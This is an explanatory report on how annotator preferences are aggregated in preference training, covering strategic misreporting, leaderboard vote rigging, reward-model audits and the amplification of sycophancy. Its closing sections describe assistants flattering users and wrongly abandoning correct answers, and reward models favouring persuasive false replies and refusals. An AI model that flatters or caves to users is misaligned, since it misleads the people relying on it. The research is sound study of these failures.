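Suppose three annotators each rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 1 to 10. Two want a 4 and one wants a 7, and the developer uses the mean, which is 5. If the third annotator reports 10, the mean rises to 6, which is closer to the 7 that person wants. If the other two also exaggerate and report 1, none of the three reports reflects what its annotator wants, and the mean falls to 4, which is what those two wanted. The third annotator can't raise it again because 10 is the highest rating.

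With the median, the middle value of the three, the result is 4 whether the third annotator reports 10 or any other number. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) explains that the median is strategyproof when people choose a point on a line and like a result less the further it is from their own ideal. But the median also ignores how far the third annotator is from the others.

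### Preference training as a Borda count

Annotators usually compare answers instead of choosing numbers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators have different aims and the reward model can't tell who gave which label, standard preference training ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to each of the other answers.

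For example, a user asks whether to quit a job to become a musician. One reply is frank about the risks, one is encouraging, and one refuses to give advice. All five annotators like the refusal least. Three prefer the frank reply to the encouraging one, and the other two prefer the encouraging one. The table shows what happens if those two falsely mark the refusal as better than the frank reply.

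| Reply | Wins with honest labels | Borda score | Wins after two people misreport | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% against encouraging, 100% against refusal | 80% | 60% against encouraging, 60% against refusal | 60% |
| Encouraging | 40% against frank, 100% against refusal | 70% | 40% against frank, 100% against refusal | 70% |
| Refusal | 0% against both | 0% | 40% against frank, 0% against encouraging | 20% |

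The encouraging reply now comes first, although 60% of the labels comparing the two still favour the frank reply. If the other three annotators retaliate by marking the refusal above the encouraging reply, the frank reply wins again with 60%. But the refusal, which nobody wanted, then scores 50%, ahead of the encouraging reply at 40%.

Annotators with strong preferences have a particular reason to vote strategically, because a label counts the same however much the annotator cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although poorer students lose much more from this than richer ones gain. A poorer student can give replies about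 the grants a better chance by ranking the strongest competing replies below worthless ones.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues took the incentive to misreport from voting theory and did not observe annotators acting on it. To act on it, annotators would also need some idea of how developers combine their labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic only "once they understand the aggregation rule".

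The incentive also depends on what developers do with the labels before training. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many take a majority vote on each comparison, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, the frank reply would still win both of its contests after the two annotators misreported, so it would stay first. But a majority vote requires several labels per comparison, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one.

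A more recent result seems to contradict the Borda argument. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that pooled preference training gives annotators no reason to lie in one idealised case, where annotators always pick the answer they prefer and the finished model chooses between pairs of options drawn from the same mix as in training. A false label then only makes the model more likely to choose the option the annotator likes less. If the two annotators in the example lied, they would get a model that sometimes refused when it could have been frank, which they don't want.

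The two results differ because Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer looks for the single answer with the highest score, so lying about one pair can help an annotator's favourite win overall. That assumption seems closer to how developers train chatbots, which can write any reply and learn to write ones that score well. Annotators therefore probably still have an incentive to misreport in practice.

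### Training rules that resist misreporting

Developers can reward honest effort with bonuses, and they can also change how they combine labels so that lying doesn't help. All the rules researchers have proposed for this have drawbacks or work only under certain conditions.

In the cautiousness example, the median fits what people wanted less closely than the mean does. Statisticians often measure fit by adding up the squared distances between the result and what each person wanted. The mean of 5 gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while the median of 4 gives 0 + 0 + 9 = 9, which is 50% more. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that the median can at most double this error. For a formula with d adjustable coefficients, their best rule without randomness can multiply the error by up to d + 1, and no such rule can guarantee less. With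 15 coefficients, the error can therefore be up to 16 times as large.

Adding randomness can help a lot. Huang and colleagues' randomised rule picks some people by lottery, matches their reports exactly, then fits everyone else's as closely as possible. If people care about the distance from their ideal rather than its square, the expected error stays below double the minimum for any number of coefficients. These results concern linear regression, which predicts numbers from known features, so they don't carry over directly to large reward models.

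Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one annotator who disagrees with everyone else can ruin a model trained on preference labels with an existing method, by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But making the method fully strategyproof, so that no annotator can gain by lying, can be just as damaging. With k annotators, any such method may deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 2.5% with 40 annotators. This follows from a theorem about voting, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter's choice or have only two possible outcomes.

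Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a rule that is approximately strategyproof. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each annotator's labels.
2. Take the median of each coefficient across annotators.
3. Choose the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates the data allow.

The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator, so quadrupling n halves it. The model also approaches the best possible one as annotators and labels increase, but the labels have to increase faster because one part of the bound on the model's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of annotators. Doubling the number of annotators without raising that part requires four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many in total. The requester also has to record who gave each label. The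 proof assumes that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to measure how much benefit is lost under a simpler rule. For each question, the rule picks one annotator at random and answers as that person would, so nobody gains by misreporting. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, it lost 26% of the benefit that the best single model could have provided. The loss was 15.7% for choices about which patient should get a kidney and 41.8% for dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit, where people disagreed more. These figures depend on the assumptions that researchers can compare the strength of different people's preferences and that a few features of the options explain those preferences. In the idealised case where pooled training is strategyproof, it is equivalent to this lottery if each annotator supplies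 the same share of labels for every question. Developers may therefore already be incurring much of this loss.

It is easier to get honest answers from workers when the requester can check them later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of a navigation app that can compare drivers' reports with data from road sensors. They prove that workers do best by telling the truth under a rule that gives more weight to those whose earlier reports were accurate. With this rule, the average extra loss per round, compared with always following the most accurate worker, shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, whereas under a median rule it need not shrink to zero. The method can't settle questions of taste or values, such as whether a condolence message was warm enough, because no sensor can check the answers.

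### Unpaid voters on public leaderboards

The votes of volunteers determine the public ranking of models on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, so voters have an obvious way to influence a result. They can pick either answer, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. This makes it harder to favour a company, but determined voters can often work out which model wrote an answer.

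The site doesn't reward visitors for voting carefully. Some may want a favourite company to win, or have money at stake in the ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found no studies of what motivates an average visitor, so the share of careless or partisan votes is unknown.

They tested how much damage such votes could do, using 55,000 published votes on 64 models. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th and another fell from 36th to 41st. These two had started only three places apart, so the shifts probably reflect how closely bunched the models were more than which kind of model benefits from careless voting. When 10% of the votes were partisan instead, all three models rose by at least four places.

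Far fewer votes may be enough if someone chooses them well. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations with about 1.7 million past votes that a few hundred new ones could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the number at roughly a thousand, also in a simulation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes, without adding any, was enough to change the top of a ranking.

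These shares are much smaller than 10% because the researchers picked the votes that would have the most effect, and because it is easy to swap two models that are nearly tied. Such a swap only slightly misstates the models' quality, but it may matter a lot to the companies. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's chief scientist cited a high score on the site as proof of a successful release.

By late 2024, the operators were using software to block bots, limiting the daily votes from each internet address, and comparing each voter's choices with past votes. Zhao and colleagues still got automated votes past these checks, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. The researchers who had estimated that manipulation would take a thousand votes then worked with the operators on stronger defences, which by their analysis make it substantially more expensive.

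Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. If the site tested a model before its release, the score stays preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its data so outsiders can check the results. The 1,000-vote minimum protects against chance more than against partisans, since 100 committed voters could supply a tenth of those votes if each cast one vote involving the model.

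*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends verified logins and a check for people whose votes always help the same model, since an ordinary voter's choices should sometimes hurt it. The check works less well if a group spreads dishonest votes among its members or mixes them with honest ones. Supporters can also shift a ranking with honest votes by mostly asking the kinds of questions their favourite model answers best.

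Operators also can't simply remove voters who disagree with the rest, because a partisan vote on an open-ended question looks much like an honest difference of opinion. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to such questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

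Leaderboard votes can also end up in training. Researchers have used data from open platforms like Arena to train reward models, and Arena shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests.

### Whether paid annotators do the same

There appears to be no documented case of paid annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. Evidence that people misreport strategically comes from other settings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which people misreported more when researchers combined their answers by least squares, which works like the mean, than when they used a strategyproof method. They also cite Zara store managers, who often inflated their requests for popular items because head office used the requests to decide what to send.

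Crowdworkers also misreport, but they do it for money. Hao and Duan cite research on Mechanical Turk workers who falsely claimed to have the background or equipment required for better-paid tasks. These workers wanted access to the tasks and may not have cared what the requester did with their answers.

Paid annotators are in a worse position to steer a result than the store managers were. Many don't know which company they are working for, let alone how it combines their labels, and they can lose a bonus or their place on the project if they give a false label on a golden question.

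Individual annotators also have little power over the result. In the cautiousness example, one person out of three moved the mean by a whole point by reporting 10 instead of 7. Among 1,000 annotators, the same lie would move it by 0.003. If 100 of them want more caution and each exaggerates by three points, the mean moves by 0.3, unless others exaggerate in the opposite direction. Someone who only wants to change the model has almost no reason to lie alone, although lying takes so little effort that a person with strong feelings might do it anyway.

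One annotator can have more influence on a rare subject. If a dataset of 100,000 labels includes only 200 about a particular border dispute, someone who supplies 20 of those has provided a tenth of the evidence on it. Some training rules also give certain people extra weight. MaxMin-RLHF, for instance, trains a model to do as well as possible for whoever benefits least from it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that annotators can manipulate this method. People who exaggerate how badly a model serves them may gain more influence over it.

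Annotators who share an aim can move the result without coordinating. If the lawyers on a project all want a model to send people to a lawyer, each may mark down answers that explain how to handle a dispute alone, even when the advice is good. Their labels will agree, and a developer who sees only the labels can't tell whether the lawyers are protecting their profession or think the advice is risky.

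## Audits that follow the labels into reward models

A developer who suspects that lawyers are marking down do-it-yourself legal advice can count how often they do it, but can't tell why from the labels. Outside researchers who audit preference data have the same problem, usually with fewer records. A public dataset typically contains the prompts, the competing answers and the choice between them. A few datasets also give each annotator a number or include written reasons for some choices. If a reward model trained on the data is also public, auditors can use it to score any text. But auditors almost never know who the annotators thought would see their choices.

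### SEAL: reward models before and after Anthropic's data

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied the effect of Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless data on a reward model. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations and two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both models have the same base and were trained on the same three datasets of answers and summaries. Only the later one was also trained on Anthropic's data, so comparing the two gives a good idea of what that data added.

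GPT-4 Turbo read every conversation and answered questions about the last response, such as whether it was helpful, harmless, eloquent, positive in tone or a refusal. Revel and colleagues called helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features, which training should teach, and the other 17 "spoiler" features, which a reward model might learn by accident.

They then estimated how much each feature adds to a score:

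r(answer) = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β, called a feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. The constant α differs from prompt to prompt, so the estimates come from comparing answers to the same prompt.

Harmlessness's imprint rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while eloquence's fell from 1.40 to 0.81. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 2.09 means an annotator would pick the harmless answer 89% of the time, compared with 30% for a gap of −0.85. The later model also rewarded refusals and a positive tone more than the earlier one did.

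This is fairly strong evidence that training on the labels changed what the reward model scores highly. It is much weaker evidence about the annotators' motives, because asking which of two replies is more harmful favours refusals even if no annotator cares about looking responsible.

### Pairs with no clear winner

The later model scored the annotators' choice higher in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". In their abstract, they apply this figure to pairs where a language model disagreed with the annotators, but they calculated it from the whole dataset.

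| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the annotators | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

Many of the pairs may have contained little for the model to learn, even though the word "resistance" suggests that it failed to learn. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of pairs, and when the researchers read entries, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either. For example, it is hard to say which reply is better in a pair where a user wants to put bullet holes in a Chinese flag. One reply tells the user to find another way to express themselves, and the other tells them to stop asking questions about the United States government.

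The reward model usually gave the two answers in a pair similar scores, so a tiny difference could decide whether it agreed with the annotator. Disagreement was also more common when the rejected answer had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones, which could mean that some labels were mistakes. The model's 74% agreement with annotators isn't obviously poor, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about as often. A slight wish to look respectable could most easily decide a label when the two answers are close, but SEAL can't distinguish that from a random choice.

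The percentages in the last column of the table must have been calculated without the 73% of pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference, or they couldn't be so high. Revel and colleagues think the low figure of 34% shows that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model apply a shared standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'.

Part of the disagreement, however, comes from how they worked out GPT-4 Turbo's preference. They put helpfulness first, so if one answer was helpful but harmful and the other was harmless but unhelpful, they counted GPT-4 Turbo as preferring the harmful one. A crowdworker who followed the instructions for the harmlessness task would have rejected that answer and so would count as disagreeing.

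Revel and colleagues also had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the annotator rose by 13%. This suggests that cheerful phrasing earns some reward regardless of content. But their measure of tone is not very reliable. In the appendix to their 2024 preprint, they report that labels for tone and eloquence from two smaller models sometimes had no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's.

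### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

SEAL can only find features that its researchers thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had software look for features in seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
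2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four of 32 features.
3. Have a language model put each feature into words, and keep only the descriptions that also fit new pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The results differ sharply between datasets:

| Source of the judgments | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
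|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Arena visitors | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena visitors | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| PRISM participants | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM participants | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit users | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
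| Reddit users | Makes a witty joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

Flippant jokes also helped an answer on Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data, so a developer who mixes these datasets trains on labels that partly contradict each other.

The opposite results on refusals could have several causes, because the two datasets differ in their instructions, prompts and people. Someone who types a request into Arena usually wants an answer to it, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies. The crowdworkers also had a requester to please, so self-presentation might explain some of the contrast. The results therefore don't show that Arena's visitors have different morals from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

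The labels also depend on which answers annotators had to choose between. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, another of the datasets, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers expressing diverse values, and these differed mostly in content. Movva and colleagues therefore separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, if no pair contains one answer that refuses and one that doesn't, the labels can't show what annotators think of refusals.

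In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. An auditor could easily have mistaken the result for indifference to the environment, though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark sustainability down in conversations where it is relevant.

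Across five datasets, the features captured on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance at predicting labels, but only 30% on Anthropic's data, which SEAL used. So most of what makes those labels predictable has no simple description yet.

Movva and colleagues also tested directly how labels affect a reward model. They took the 1,000 Arena pairs that most strongly showed a refusal losing to an unsafe answer, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. A small set of labels can evidently have a large effect on a reward model, whatever the annotators' reasons for choosing them.

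### Opinions and stereotypes in reward models

Some auditors test the reward model directly instead of examining the labels. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven publicly available reward models score the answers to Pew survey questions and turned the scores into percentages. If "yes" scores one point more than "no", for example, the model's "opinion" is 73% yes and 27% no. If 60% of some group said yes, the model differs from that group by 13 percentage points, which gives an alignment of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

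How well a model matched people's opinions depended mainly on which model was tested. On questions built from PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt hardly improved the match with that group.

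This doesn't show that the annotators came from the South. A reward model whose scores are all close together will produce nearly equal percentages, which will resemble those of whichever group is most evenly divided. Elle also collected most of the results in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (earlier titled *Misaligned by Reward*), Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether 27 models favour socially undesirable answers. The five models they studied most closely picked the safer of two responses 84% to 92% of the time, and the action that followed a social norm 88% to 95% of the time.

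They did worse on stereotypes. One test pairs a stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, scored the stereotype higher in 51% of pairs, which looks almost neutral. But the average hides opposite leanings:

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
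| Religion | 78 | 40% |

Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven leaned against them. The models with the highest scores on a standard benchmark were among those that leaned against racial stereotypes.

These results contain no information about annotators, so they can't show whether self-presentation explains the difference between race and gender. Annotators may take more care over race because they worry more about seeming racist than about seeming old-fashioned on who becomes a nurse, but other findings in the same study suggest other explanations. In a second gender test, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while another model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored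 the female version higher in 65%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that this kind of gender preference depends mostly on the individual training run. They also found that a reward model's base model family predicted its avoidance of stereotypes better than its benchmark rank did.

The wording of a test can affect the results as much as the reward model does. Skywork-8B's figure for the male version fell from 73% to 61% when the prompt explicitly asked it to complete the text. On a test of everyday morality, the reward model INF-ORM-70B went from 39% correct to almost 100% when the prompt stated the task. An auditor who used only the original wording might have blamed the preference data for errors caused by a badly posed question.

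### Leanings from before preference training

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it may already favor some answers before it is trained on any labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on the same preference data with the same settings. They then had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

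The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Two of the existing reward models were built by the same developer with the same data. The one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" first, and the one built on Gemma ranked "Love" first. The base models had the same leanings before reward training.

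Training on about 77,000 comparisons narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons shrank it substantially, but reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after that much data. One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, although earlier work by members of the same team found similar patterns in slightly longer answers.

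An auditor who looks at a single finished reward model therefore can't tell whether its leanings came from annotators. SEAL is less prone to this problem because it compares two models that share a base, which shows how scores changed after further training. Movva and colleagues avoid it when they study the labels directly.

### Separating the possible causes

Even when a pattern clearly comes from the labels, several causes can produce the same numbers. Suppose refusals compete with helpful answers, and

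log-odds that the refusal wins = q + cW + dI

Here q is how much better annotators honestly think the refusal is. W is 1 if they expect someone to review their choices and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if the instructions favour caution and 0 otherwise. The numbers c and d measure how strongly W and I affect the choice.

If q is 0 and c and d are both 0.4, refusals win 50% of the time with neither influence, 60% with one and 69% with both. If every annotator in the dataset worked under both influences, the auditor sees only the 69%. The auditor would see the same figure if annotators sincerely preferred refusals (q = 0.8) and neither influence had any effect. Randomly assigning annotators to the four combinations of W and I would separate the two explanations.

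Other causes call for other records:

| Possible cause of a reward for refusals | Record that would help | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to look good | Whether annotators expected a review, assigned at random | Refusals win more often when annotators expect a review |
| Instructions | The version each annotator read, assigned at random | The win rate changes with the version |
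| Pool of annotators | Annotator numbers and backgrounds, with several people judging each pair | Some people favour refusals much more than others do under the same conditions |
| Answers on offer | Every answer shown and how a model produced it | Refusals lose once a thoughtful alternative is available |
| No settled opinion | Repeated pairs and randomly varied wording | Choices change between showings or wordings |
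| Base model | Reward models trained on the same labels from different bases | The reward for refusals changes although the labels don't |

The same records would help to explain a reward for polite phrasing.

Where datasets include annotator ID numbers, researchers can already use them to study how preferences differ between annotators. In Community Alignment, answers with lists usually beat answers in paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The penalty for mentioning sustainability also varied with annotators' politics and country. Such differences show that a result depends on who is judging, but they don't explain why. Two groups may have different values, or they may disagree about which answer looks respectable, as black and white respondents to Pew's phone survey seemed to. Comparing annotators also can't reveal a motive that they all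 share.

Showing annotators the same pairs twice could reveal a steady wish to look good only if the requester changed something between showings. For example, the requester could tell a random half of the annotators that nobody will look at their second set of choices.

Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal their motives. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment with the features their software found. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random. This is good evidence that the software finds things people notice. But an annotator who chose a refusal to look responsible would probably write that the refusal was the responsible answer.

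Some of these records would be easy to publish, since an annotator number and the version of the instructions need only two more columns in a dataset. But random assignment has to happen while people are still judging, so nobody can add it to the datasets that auditors study now.

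## Sycophancy: from annotators' approval to a flattering model

People tend to approve of answers that agree with the user, and a model trained on that approval can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users even when they are wrong. Audits usually stop at the labels or the reward model, but researchers have traced this pattern into the behaviour of a released chatbot.

### Agreement in the labels

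In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in preference data.

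They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much its feature affects the prediction. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

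No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives their results for three datasets. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

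| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless. For instance, when the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer led by over 14 points among both Anthropic's crowdworkers and Arena's visitors.

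Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. That seems right for the averages, but the 23-point margin on Arena concerns claims that a model should challenge. A model could also learn from the harmless cases that agreement is generally rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong. The researchers raise this possibility but did not train a model on the labels to test it.

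### Choosing a persuasive wrong answer

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people and reward models would choose a sycophantic answer over a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each misconception, they wrote a prompt in which a user states it and asks for a comment. The sycophantic reply agreed with the user and argued the case well, because they had generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

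The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it favored replies that gave an explanation. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic reply with an explained correction. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of the false answers evidently convinced the workers, who could not use the internet or otherwise check facts. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they weren't enjoying being told they were right.

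Picking the answer with the highest reward doesn't always prevent sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues took 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and selected the best one for each of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal judge, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, still ended up with a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time.

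### How a bias in labels becomes a gap in reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when a bias like this makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and pairs in which one answer agrees with that belief and the other corrects it. The quantity that matters is the average log-odds that annotators pick the agreeing answer:

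B = average of log(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' choices exactly, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average whenever B is above zero. For example, if annotators pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair, B is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and agreeing answers score about 0.20 higher. If the formula fits less well, B has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

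Annotators can choose the agreeing answer most of the time and still produce a reward model that slightly favours corrections on average. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, and in the tenth, where it endorses something absurd, it wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all choices, but B is about −0.09 because the lopsided pair counts for so much.

### Why optimisation enlarges the gap

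The language model next learns to write answers that score well. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, at the ideal end point of training,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Here β is the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the drift penalty λ in the derivation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Cov is the covariance over those same answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than correcting ones. Training therefore makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

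Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Answers that correct the belief score 0 and answers that agree with it score 0.20, as they would if annotators picked agreement 55% of the time. With β = 5, a correcting answer has a weight of 1 and an agreeing one has a weight of 2.73. Z is 0.2 × 2.73 + 0.8 × 1, or about 1.35. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.73 − 1), or about 0.28. Dividing 0.28 by 1.35 gives a rise of 21 percentage points, so the trained model agrees 41% of the time.

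| Strength of optimisation (β) | Weight of an agreeing answer | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 65% |

At β = 10, the model agrees more often than the annotators chose agreement. All rows use the same labels and differ only in how strongly training optimizes for them.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed with the false belief 1% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise this to 2.7%. A model that reliably gives the right answer is therefore somewhat protected, because it rarely produces a sycophantic answer for training to reward.

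When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the average rewards. Strong optimisation can give a different result because it favours very high scores. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.3 and one in ten, written with unusual charm, scores 1. Agreeing answers then score worse on average than corrections. With β = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With β = 5, the charming answers become the majority and agreement rises to 79%.

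Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on public reward models. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where endorsements had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the rest.

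This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour. The step from labels to reward depends on the proof, because the experiment used already trained reward models, whose biases may come partly from their base models. The results also imply that optimisation reduces sycophancy on most of these questions.

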